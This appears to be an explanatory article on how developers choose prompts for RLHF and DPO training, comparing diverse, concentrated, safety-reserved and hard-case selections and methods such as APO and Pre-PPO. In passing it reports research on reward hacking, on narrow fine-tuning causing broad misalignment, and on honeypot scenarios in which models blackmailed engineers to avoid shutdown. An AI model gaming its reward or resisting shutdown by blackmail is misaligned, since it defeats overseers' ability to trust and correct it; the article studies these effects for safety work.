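# Choosing prompts for RLHF: diversity, task concentration, reserved refusal prompts and hard cases

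## How prompts enter RLHF and what the four strategies choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own answers. Developers use it, along with several related methods, to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. They can pay for only a limited number of judgements, so they must choose which requests the model answers during this training.

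A prompt here means the whole input that the model must answer, including the user's request, any system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and any definitions of tools the model may call. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which is better. The labelling budget is the number of pairs, or of training examples, that a developer can collect or use. It depends heavily on who does the labelling. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge answers to the 271,000 prompts behind one open model costs about $10,000, or less than four cents a prompt. Careful human labels, especially from experts, are expensive, so the choice of prompts matters most when a developer relies on them.

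### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later work still follows the same outline. Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate answers that about 40 contractors had written for roughly 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each prompt in another set, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.

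In the last step they trained the policy, the language model that users will eventually use, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy towards answers that score higher. No person judges the answers during this step. A penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives as the main reason that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from the SFT model ends up being trained on scores that mean little.

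To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r(a) and r(b) are the two scores. Suppose the reward model gives a a score of 2.0 and b a score of 1.0. The difference, or reward gap, is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose a roughly 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the labeller did choose a, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose b, the loss is about 1.31, and the pair pulls the scores much harder.

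The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparing two recipes therefore gives the reward model no direct information about how to rank two summaries of a contract. It can affect that ranking only through features that the reward model uses for both, such as whether an answer does what the request asked. The case for each strategy depends on how much the reward model shares such features across kinds of prompt, which is an empirical question.

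Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. An answer's implicit score is how much more probable the policy makes it than the frozen copy does, and these scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula. Pairs that the scores rank wrongly get more weight.

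InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. A reward model scored the responses, so the developers could train the policy on prompts for which nobody had compared responses. Standard DPO can only train on prompts that have a labelled pair of responses. Many experiments on prompt selection use DPO, or SFT alone, because both need less compute and are simpler to run. Their results may not hold when the policy is trained with a separate reward model.

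### Three sets of prompts

A developer who follows the full recipe thus chooses prompts three times. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The first two sets combined requests from users of OpenAI's API with prompts that the contractors wrote, while the PPO set contained only the users' requests.

Recent open models show the same division on a larger scale. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 DPO pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). A program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, so this stage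 needs no preference labels but can only use prompts with checkable answers. The sets differ in content as well as size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of Olmo 3's data with 159,882 logic puzzles in SFT and none in DPO. SFT has 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and DPO has 30,248.

Such differences make sense because each stage has its own requirements. A prompt is useful for SFT if somebody can supply a good answer to imitate. It is useful for comparison if the model's answers differ in quality and the labeller can tell which is better. For policy training, the reward has to stay reliable on whatever the policy writes. A hard proof problem with a published solution meets the SFT condition, but it may be useless for comparison if every sampled attempt contains an error the labeller cannot spot.

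In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested this on open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4o write coding problems, maths problems and requests with precise constraints (an exact number of paragraphs, say), each from the viewpoint of an invented persona. When they removed all this persona data from SFT of the 8-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 86.2 to 84.5 on the HumanEval coding test, from 31.5 to 30.1 on the MATH test, and from 72.8 to 53.6 on IFEval, which checks precise constraints. At the DPO stage, persona pairs for precise instructions again raised the IFEval score, but the maths and coding pairs did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score. The contrast between the two stages is only suggestive, because the SFT gains in maths and coding were small and the score on a second maths test, GSM8K, rose slightly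 when the persona data was removed.

The same team compared 100,000 prompts already used in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better DPO results, but the best final mix contained both.

Behaviour learned at one stage can also weaken at the next. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, rose from 12.4% to 33.5% and then 34.5%. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions also lost safety points between SFT and DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the instruction-following version 3.0% after SFT,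 and the final version 3.9%. DPO raised the rate in both the instruction-following and the reasoning branch. These figures don't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the training objective and the answers also changed. But a safety score taken after SFT may overstate how safe the finished model is.

### Four ways to spend 10,000 comparisons

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer controls which prompts go to labellers, but that most practical implementations draw them uniformly at random from a pool. The mix of prompts that labellers see therefore roughly matches the mix in the pool. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, 45.6% of the user prompts asked for open-ended generation and 1.9% for extracting information from a text. Ten thousand random draws from that distribution would yield about 4,560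 generation prompts and 190 extraction prompts.

Consider instead a developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons and plans their use, with one comparison for each prompt. (That last condition is not trivial. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. At 36 each, the whole budget would cover fewer than 280 prompts.)

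The developer could choose a diverse set of prompts, one that covers as many kinds of request as possible. For example, it could buy 200 comparisons on each of 50 task types, from translation to travel planning. The developer hopes that the reward model will learn what good answers have in common across these tasks, and that the same qualities will matter on new tasks. But 200 comparisons may be too few for the reward model to learn to tell a sound proof from one that is merely plausible.

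A concentrated set draws mostly or wholly on one task family. Here it would put 8,000 comparisons on coding and 2,000 on everything else. This clearly suits a coding product. Using one for a general assistant assumes that habits learned on code, such as keeping to the specification or reporting that a test failed, will show up in other work.

In a safety-hedged set, the developer reserves a fixed share of a general set for requests that the model should refuse, for example 9,000 general comparisons and 1,000 refusals, in case ordinary comparisons teach nothing about refusing. The labelling rule also matters. When users asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A thousand harmful requests labelled under the training rule could teach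 a model to comply with them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested this kind of split at the same scale, but with SFT examples instead of comparisons. It used three sets of 10,000 records, one half safety and half general, one all safety and one all general.

Finally, the developer could use all 10,000 on hard cases, which can mean either difficult comparisons or adversarial prompts. A difficult comparison is a preference pair that the model or the reward model has trouble ranking correctly. Its subject may be harmless, as with two nearly equal summaries of a news story. An adversarial prompt is written to draw out behaviour the model was trained to avoid. A labeller may easily tell which of two answers to it is better, if one refuses and the other gives instructions for a poison. Selecting either kind takes extra work before labelling starts, because the developer needs a large pool of candidates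 and a model to try them on, or people who are good at writing attacks.

In practice, developers blend these approaches. Based on Lambert and colleagues' counts, about 36% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts were maths, 15% were coding, and 12% were safety prompts or other requests that the model shouldn't fully comply with. The pure versions are still worth comparing, because when a blend performs well, its results don't show which parts were responsible.

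### How far an improvement reaches

Transfer is improvement on prompts or situations that were not in the training data, but studies use the word for very different degrees of generalization. The most modest is success on new prompts of the same kind, such as unseen coding problems after training on coding problems. InstructGPT's main test measured this kind of transfer. Its prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data, but who used the same interface and asked for much the same things as the customers whose requests were.

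Success on new topics requires broader generalization. The policy still answers questions in a chat, but on subjects that the training prompts left out or barely covered. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. They tested this informally and gave no success rate.

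The usual change of format is from chat to tool use, where the model sends emails, runs commands or browses the web instead of only describing how to. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in chat may not refuse them when it has tools. *AgentAlign* (2025) found that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family refused only 21.6% of harmful tool-use tasks, and 44.3% with an added instruction to refuse them. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that safety-trained models refused harmful tasks less often after fine-tuning on ordinary agent tasks. Whether tool use is out of distribution, meaning different in kind from the training prompts, depends on the model. Olmo 3's SFT prompts, for example, included function-calling data (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

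Broad audits of misaligned behaviour are the most demanding tests. They check for deception, sabotage and similar conduct across many situations, including conduct that no training prompt addressed. One reason to run them is a finding by Betley and colleagues, summarised in *ClawSafety* (2026), that fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can cause misaligned behaviour in areas unrelated to code. A test confined to the training task or neighbouring topics could miss this effect completely.

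The common evaluation measures differ in how far along this range they reach.

| Measure | What it counts | Reach in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's | New prompts of the same kind; new topics if the test set contains them |
| Reward-model accuracy | Preference pairs, kept out of training, that the reward model ranks as the labeller did | New prompts of the same kind; new topics if the pairs come from elsewhere |
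| Attack success rate | Adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer | New prompts or new topics, depending on the attacks seen in training; new formats if the tasks involve tools |
| False refusal rate | Harmless prompts that the model refuses | As for attack success rate |
| Honeypot evaluation | Staged scenarios in which the model takes an opportunity to misbehave | New formats; part of a broad audit |

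Win rates depend on the judge, and judges differ. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A win rate also cannot replace a safety measure, since the two moved in opposite directions in Tülu 3.

A reward model's accuracy does not show how a policy trained on its scores will behave, and it depends strongly on which pairs are in the test. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Changing the prompts can reduce accuracy far more. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of a 2022 Anthropic study, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

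Attack success rate and false refusal rate are informative only together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second. Most studies measure both in chat, and low rates in chat are weak evidence that the rates will be low when a model has access to tools.

Honeypot evaluations come closest to testing the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios in which models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's companion post of the same title adds that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training at the time was standard chat-based RLHF data. A honeypot tests behaviour beyond the training prompts only if developers haven't trained on similar scenarios. If they have, a good result shows only that the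 model succeeds on new prompts of the same kind, which is why Anthropic reports results on held-out honeypots.

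## Spreading the labels over many kinds of prompt

A reward model scores every answer it receives, including answers to kinds of prompt that no labeller saw. On those prompts, nothing in its training constrains the score. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model did worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons because it had learned to score the more harmful answer higher in most of them. The strongest reason to use diverse prompts is that errors like this can be large and confident, and adding labels on familiar kinds of prompt does not remove them.

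### One odd prompt among a thousand

Das and colleagues prove a version of this claim in a simplified setting, where an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The features are numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and training estimates the weights. Only the difference between the two answers' features matters in a comparison. If z is this difference and θ* is the true weights, the true reward gap is the dot product z·θ*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap into the probability that a labeller picks the better answer.

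The developer has N prompts, can afford T labels, and draws the prompts uniformly at random. T is much smaller than N. Each prompt has two answers, one better than the other, and the features are two-dimensional:

- for the N − 1 ordinary prompts, z = (1, 0)
- for one odd prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2)
- the true weights are θ* = α(1/2, √3/2)

The gap is α/2 for every prompt, so the odd prompt is no harder to judge than the others. For example, the first feature could be how detailed an answer is and the second how accurate it is. On ordinary prompts, the better answer is more detailed, and the two answers are equally accurate. On the odd prompt, the better answer is less detailed but more accurate.

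Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which is about 13.8 when N = 1,000. The gap is therefore about 6.9, and a labeller picks the better answer 999 times in 1,000. With T = 50, all the draws miss the odd prompt with probability 0.999^50, or about 0.95. If they do, all 50 labels favour the better answer with probability about 0.95. Both happen with probability about 0.90.

When they do, every label shows only that the more detailed answer won. The proof caps the length of the estimated weight vector at α, the length of the true one. Within that cap, the weights that make the labels most probable are (13.8, 0), which puts all the weight on detail and none on accuracy. A reward model with these weights ranks the answers correctly on all 999 ordinary prompts. On the odd prompt it predicts a gap of −6.9, or 99.9% confidence in the worse answer. A policy that follows the scores gives that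 answer and loses 6.9 in true reward.

Adding more labels at random fixes this slowly. It takes about 690 labels to have an even chance of drawing the odd prompt at least once. But a single correct label on that prompt, added to 49 ordinary ones, would be enough for the fit to rank both kinds of prompt correctly.

The size of the gap was chosen to simplify the proof. If the true gap were 1.0, labellers would disagree more often, and the labels would determine the weight on detail but not the weight on accuracy. A fit that favours small weights would set the accuracy weight to zero and still get the odd prompt wrong, though with less confidence.

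### The worst prompt and the average prompt

The theorem concerns a policy's suboptimality gap, which is its largest loss of true reward on any prompt. Uniform sampling gives a gap of 6.9, but the average loss over the thousand prompts is only about 0.007, because the policy answers 999 of them correctly. A test on 200 random prompts would include the one it gets wrong less than a fifth of the time, and would then record one error in 200. A developer who wants a good average win rate can reasonably ignore the theorem, but it matters much more to one who worries about rare requests with serious consequences. An assistant that answered a million requests a day in the same proportions would give a thousand confidently wrong answers a day.

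The result also supports variety less strongly than it first appears to. The 999 ordinary prompts could cover 999 subjects, from tax law to gardening, as long as the better answer differs from the worse one in the same way each time. Spreading the labels evenly over subjects would then miss the unusual prompt just as often. The reward model needs labels in the directions that few prompts exhibit. Collecting 200 comparisons on each of 50 task types covers those directions only if they match the task types.

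Labeling prompts just because they differ from those users send may even be a poor use of the budget. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares two preference datasets, both built from the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. One used prompts from lmsys, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the other used synthetic prompts. On held-out lmsys prompts, training on lmsys gave higher average reward and a higher win rate over three runs. Scores on MT-Bench, a general chat test, fluctuated too much to show which dataset was better. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but it suggests that the prompts need to cover the kinds of requests the model will receive.

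### Choosing prompts by uncertainty

As a remedy, Das and colleagues propose Active Preference Optimization (APO), which uses the labels collected so far to choose what to label next. Each round has four steps.

1. For every prompt and every pair of answers to it, compute the uncertainty b = √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H is a running record of the directions that earlier labels covered, so b is small for a pair that resembles labelled pairs and large for one that does not.
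2. For each prompt, keep the pair of answers with the largest b.
3. Choose the prompt whose pair has the largest b overall, and send that pair to a labeller.
4. Refit the weights with the new label and add the pair's direction to H.

After T rounds the algorithm averages its successive estimates of the weights, and the final policy gives whichever answer scores highest.

In the example above, APO finds the odd prompt almost at once. Suppose that H starts as the identity matrix and that each label simply adds zzᵀ to it, as in the version used in the experiments. All the pairs begin with b = 1. After one ordinary label, b falls to 0.71 for every ordinary prompt but only to 0.94 for the odd one, so APO picks the odd prompt next. The drawback is that APO would go on alternating between the two directions, and one prompt in a thousand would end up with about half of the 50 labels.

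The guarantee is that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap shrinks at the rate O(1/√T), where T is the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the bound. The bound also grows with the number of features, d, and with √κ, where κ measures how little a label reveals when one answer is far better than the other. If labellers agree 999 times in 1,000, one more label adds almost no information about how much better the preferred answer is. At a reward gap of 6.9, κ is about 1,000, which makes the bound far too loose to be informative about a budget of 50, though it still describes how the error falls as the budget grows. It also assumes fixed features, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes them. A second version of the algorithm drops the linear reward and keeps a similar rate, with a different measure of complexity in place of d.

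Das and colleagues ran two experiments, both with a separate reward model and PPO. In the first, GPT-2 learned to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the labels in place of a labeller. The reward model was more accurate after training on 250 pairs chosen by APO (5% of the 5,000 available) than on 2,000 chosen at random (40%). A policy trained with a reward model built from 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, beat one trained with the random 40% by about 60 to 40.

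The second experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma and single-turn prompts from HH, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" rewards. With 2,000 labelled pairs for each method, APO's policy again won by about 60 to 40. But the researchers had built the pool so that 56% of the pairs were near-ties, up from 43% in the original data, and they say that random selection is more likely to do badly in such a setting.

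These two experiments show that choosing prompts by uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed for small models, which is useful. They don't test whether APO protects rare prompts, the subject of the theorem, because both results are averages over test prompts from the same sources as the training prompts.

### Labelling only what is still undecided

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to both APO's measure of success and its rule for choosing pairs. The measure, called the suboptimality gap, measures only whether the policy picks the best answer on the worst prompt. A reward model could rank the best of three answers first, swap the other two, and still have a gap of zero. That error matters because policy training also uses the scores of mediocre answers.

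Their objection to the rule concerns pairs whose order is already clear. APO looks at how wide the confidence interval around a pair's reward gap is and ignores where the interval lies. Suppose that the estimate for one pair is 3.0 ± 2.0 and for another 0.2 ± 0.5. APO labels the pair with the wider interval. But that interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0, so the better answer is already known, while the narrower one runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and leaves the order open. Zhao and Jun instead rank pairs by remaining uncertainty, the width minus the absolute value of the estimated gap:

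remaining uncertainty = D − |z·θ̂|

Here D is the half-width of the interval and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. The pairs in the example get values of −1.0 and 0.3, so the undecided pair goes to the labeller.

They show how many labels this can save in a case with d unrelated directions, where every true gap is 1 except for one small gap, ε. APO cycles through all the directions until it has resolved the hardest, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule drops each direction once it is settled, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, APO needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

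A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper plans whole batches of labels. The number of labels it needs adapts to the problem, and the main term in that number is within some factor of a lower bound for any reliable method. The factor depends on the largest true gap. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, it is about 1.2 when the largest gap is 2 and 125 when it is 6.9.

Zhao and Jun's new target also has a weakness, because it requires every pair to be ranked correctly, however small the gap in reward. At a gap of 0.1, labellers choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, and a policy that gets the pair wrong loses only 0.1 in reward. The rule can therefore assign half of its labels to the comparison that matters least. Neither method's objective quite suits a developer worried about rare but serious errors, because neither weighs mistakes by their consequences.

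On the HH data, Zhao and Jun trained only a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Over 50 runs, selecting by remaining uncertainty produced more accurate reward models than random sampling, APO and three other methods. These reward models also chose better answers from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models used as judges, although some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they leave open how an improvement in the reward model affects the final language model.

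A synthetic test in the same paper is more relevant to coverage. It had 60 easy pairs that differed in varied ways and 40 hard pairs that nearly all differed in the same way. A method that always labelled the pair closest to a tie used its labels on the hard group, left many of the easy pairs undecided, and did much worse than all the other methods. Difficulty alone was a poor guide because the hard pairs were so alike. However, the test allowed a generous number of labels, up to 20,000 for 100 pairs.

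Random selection can also be a stronger baseline than these results suggest. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another form of active selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new answers throughout training and a model labels them. The method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit score. On four models of up to 7 billion parameters, it gave no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help when training was unstable. With one judge, a small Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but lost nothing under active selection.

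This result doesn't test APO, because the rule used doesn't track which directions earlier labels covered. But it weakens any presumption that clever selection helps. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers sampled from a capable model are varied enough for random draws to provide diversity with little effort. Their averages also wouldn't show whether rare prompts had been neglected.

### Ways to measure diversity

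A common way to compare the diversity of prompt sets is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The developer can then sort the pool into clusters and measure how evenly a selection covers them using entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the selection in cluster k. If 10,000 prompts fall evenly into 50 clusters, the entropy is log 50, or 3.9. If half of them fall into one cluster and the rest spread evenly over the other 49, the entropy drops to 2.6, the same as an even spread over 14 clusters.

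Other measures use the distances between embeddings directly. One adds up the distances between all pairs of examples, and another uses each example's distance to its nearest neighbour. Facility location measures whether every item in the full pool has a close representative in the selection. These measures can disagree about the same data. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 diversity measures on 53 sets of 10,000 SFT examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each set and checked which measures predicted the model's scores on two chat tests.

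Counting distinct words predicted little, because good and bad sets had equally rich vocabularies. Duplicates barely changed the sum of all distances, since pairs of far-apart examples dominate the total. Cluster entropy and facility location gave low scores to sets of widely separated examples that trained good models. Distance measures undervalued sets with many examples from crowded regions such as maths and code, where two problems with nearly the same embedding can still teach different things.

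Yang and colleagues propose a measure called NovelSum to correct for both problems. For each example, it adds up the distances to all the others, giving the nearest neighbours most weight and increasing distances in crowded regions. Its correlation with the chat scores was 0.97, averaged over two kinds of correlation. That figure needs some caution because the researchers designed NovelSum after studying where other measures failed on the same sets. They also judged diversity measures by how well they predicted chat performance, so the high correlation doesn't show how well NovelSum predicts anything else. It did track performance on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where a different selection method worked best.

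Task labels are a simpler alternative to embeddings. Many datasets already record whether a prompt is for translation, summarisation or medical questions, so a developer can use these labels to give each task a share of the budget. But the labels record only the distinctions their creators chose to make, and a developer can't use them to find unusual cases within a familiar task.

Embedding clusters and task labels describe the prompt, at least when used to choose prompts for labelling, whereas APO's uncertainty term b describes the difference between two answers, which is what a preference label is about. Two prompts on unrelated subjects count as the same if their answers differ in the same way, and one prompt can supply several directions if the model answers it in several ways. To use b, the developer must generate answers before choosing what to label, extract features for all of them,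 and keep updating the record as labels arrive. An unusual case will still be missed if the features don't capture what makes it unusual.

### Task labels weighted by confidence

Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, choose prompts based on their task and the model's uncertainty. Their experiments use supervised finetuning (SFT), so a label is a written answer to imitate, and there is no reward model. Before training, the base model answers every prompt in the pool. Its confidence in an answer is the product of the probabilities it gave to each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers average this confidence over each task, reserve at least five examples for every task, and divide the rest among tasks in inverse proportion to their average confidence. A task with an average confidence of 0.05 gets four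 times as many of the remaining examples as one with 0.2. Within each task, they choose examples at random.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on selections from two datasets: FLAN V2, which has 1,691 tasks, and Dolly, which has eight. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, averaged over three runs.

| Training examples | Random | Equal share per task | Weighted by low confidence |
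|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2, 20,000 | 45.67 | 45.83 | 47.88 |
| FLAN V2, 30,000 | 46.28 | 46.25 | 48.34 |
| FLAN V2, 45,000 | 47.85 | 48.63 | 48.46 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 33.33 | 33.62 | 39.74 |
| Dolly, 6,000 | 34.65 | 32.65 | 38.93 |

Training on all 90,000 FLAN examples gave a score of 48.94, and training on all 13,500 Dolly examples gave 35.33. The weighted method came close to the full FLAN score with half the data, and it beat the full Dolly score with less than a quarter of the data. When GPT-4 Turbo judged chat answers, it also slightly preferred those from the weighted models to those from models trained on all the data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, no method led at every budget.

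The comparison between the columns is better evidence about diversity than the headline result. An equal share per task clearly beat random selection in only one of the five rows, was about level with it in three, and was clearly worse in one. Most of the benefit came from the weighting. On Dolly, the guaranteed minimum for all eight tasks took up 40 of the 3,000 examples, and most of the budget went to open questions, general questions and brainstorming. Because MMLU consists of questions, the largest gain in the table may have come more from concentrating on a relevant kind of task than from spreading examples across tasks.

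The results on FLAN give better support for keeping some coverage. Arabelly and colleagues also tested an earlier method on FLAN that takes all its examples from the tasks with the lowest confidence. It scored 47.50 with 20,000 examples, nearly as good as the weighted method, but increasing the number to 45,000 raised its score only to 47.66, slightly below random selection.

The confidence measure is biased against long answers because it multiplies token probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.35 in a ten-token answer and about 0.00003 in a hundred-token one. The researchers attribute the large share for open-ended tasks to their difficulty, but some of it may reflect longer answers. The method would have another problem with preference labels, because comparisons need answers that differ in quality. On the tasks where the model is least confident,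 its answers may all be poor.

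## Concentrating the labels on one task family

With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the concentrated set described earlier gives coding 40 times as many labels as an even spread over 50 task types would. If a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, as in Das and colleagues' guarantee for APO, the extra labels cut the error on coding by a factor of about six. This accuracy is most useful when good and bad answers look alike, as when two programs differ by one wrong index.

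Concentration also makes it practical to use expert labellers. A developer can hire programmers to compare programs, but would struggle to find specialists for 50 kinds of task. One expert label can replace several less accurate ones. If ordinary labellers are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, it takes a majority vote of nine of them to match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

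In some task families, such as coding, a program can check the answers. This also helps limit reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being good. A policy can exploit a learned reward model's errors, such as a tendency to overrate answers that contain certain phrases, but it has far fewer ways to exploit a program that runs the code and checks its output.

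### Verifiers, Pre-PPO and training on code first

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an RLHF system around checkable answers. They used PPO to train two models, with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Verifiers scored tasks such as programming, where a sandbox could run the code. On other tasks, a generative reward model trained on pairwise human preferences compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. For maths and other reasoning tasks, the reference was the known solution. For creative writing, which has no known solution, a Bradley–Terry reward model picked the best of several answers from the SFT model as the reference.

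The learning curves support the claim that checkable answers make a reward harder to exploit. Test scores on tasks with verifiers rose throughout training. On tasks where the generative reward model had known solutions, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where it had only the SFT model's best answers, scores peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell. The tasks differed as well as the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but one would expect this order if reward hacking were the cause.

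The researchers' rule for choosing prompts, Pre-PPO, grew out of a failed attempt to use more of them. They added five million new prompts to an original one million, and performance did not improve. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above 0.5, the level at which the reward model rates an answer equal to the reference. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference, and that reward hacking was most common and most severe at the highest scores. Pre-PPO therefore selects prompts with low scores:

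1. The smaller model answers the new prompts, and the generative reward model scores its answers.
2. The scores are normalised within each task domain, because typical scores differ between domains.
3. The 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores join the original million, and training starts again.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. A low score is only a rough guide to a prompt's value, because the rule dropped some maths and logic prompts whose answers differed in small but important ways. Restoring them improved performance slightly.

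Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, gradually adding maths and ending with the full mix of domains. The table gives scores on the harder of their two test sets. The baseline is PPO on the original million prompts.

| Ability | 150B: baseline | 150B: Pre-PPO | 150B: Pre-PPO, code and maths first | 25B: gain from both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
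| Logical reasoning | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 | +0.8 |
| Science, technology and maths (STEM) | 28.0 | 30.8 | 31.9 | +3.0 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 | +1.1 |
| Language processing | 29.5 | 32.3 | 32.3 | +0.6 |
| Knowledge | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.5 | +0.7 |
| Contextual understanding | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.6 | +0.6 |
| Out-of-distribution tasks | 35.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 | +0.4 |
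| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 | +1.2 |

On the larger model, Pre-PPO accounts for most of the overall gain. Putting code and maths first added only 0.3 points to the overall score. It raised STEM and coding by just over a point each and lowered the out-of-distribution score by 0.8. Human evaluators scored the larger model at 67.6 overall with the combined method, against 64.4 for the baseline. Their scores rose by 3.9 points in STEM, which was statistically significant, and by 3.8 in coding, which was not.

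Training on code and maths first changes the order of the prompts without concentrating the set on those tasks. Shen and colleagues used roughly as many maths and coding prompts as in their first run, and training still ended on a general mix. The prompts were also for policy training, where scoring is automatic, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks a developer should use preference labels on. Pre-PPO is closer to choosing hard cases than to favouring one task family.

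The order of training can have much larger effects than these. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Training on maths and then science gave 83.3% on a maths test and 40.8% on a science test, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. But when the researchers added logic puzzles as a third domain, training on all three together averaged 71.9%, compared with 69.3% for the best sequence and 56.3% for the worst, so a developer who is unsure of the right order loses little by mixing the domains.

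### What maths and code training does for other skills

Labels concentrated on one task family have to improve a general assistant's other skills too. Several experiments test this by running reinforcement learning on maths or code alone and then measuring other skills. They use verifiable rewards, so their results apply to preference labels only by analogy, but they show how much a narrow reward can affect performance outside the trained task.

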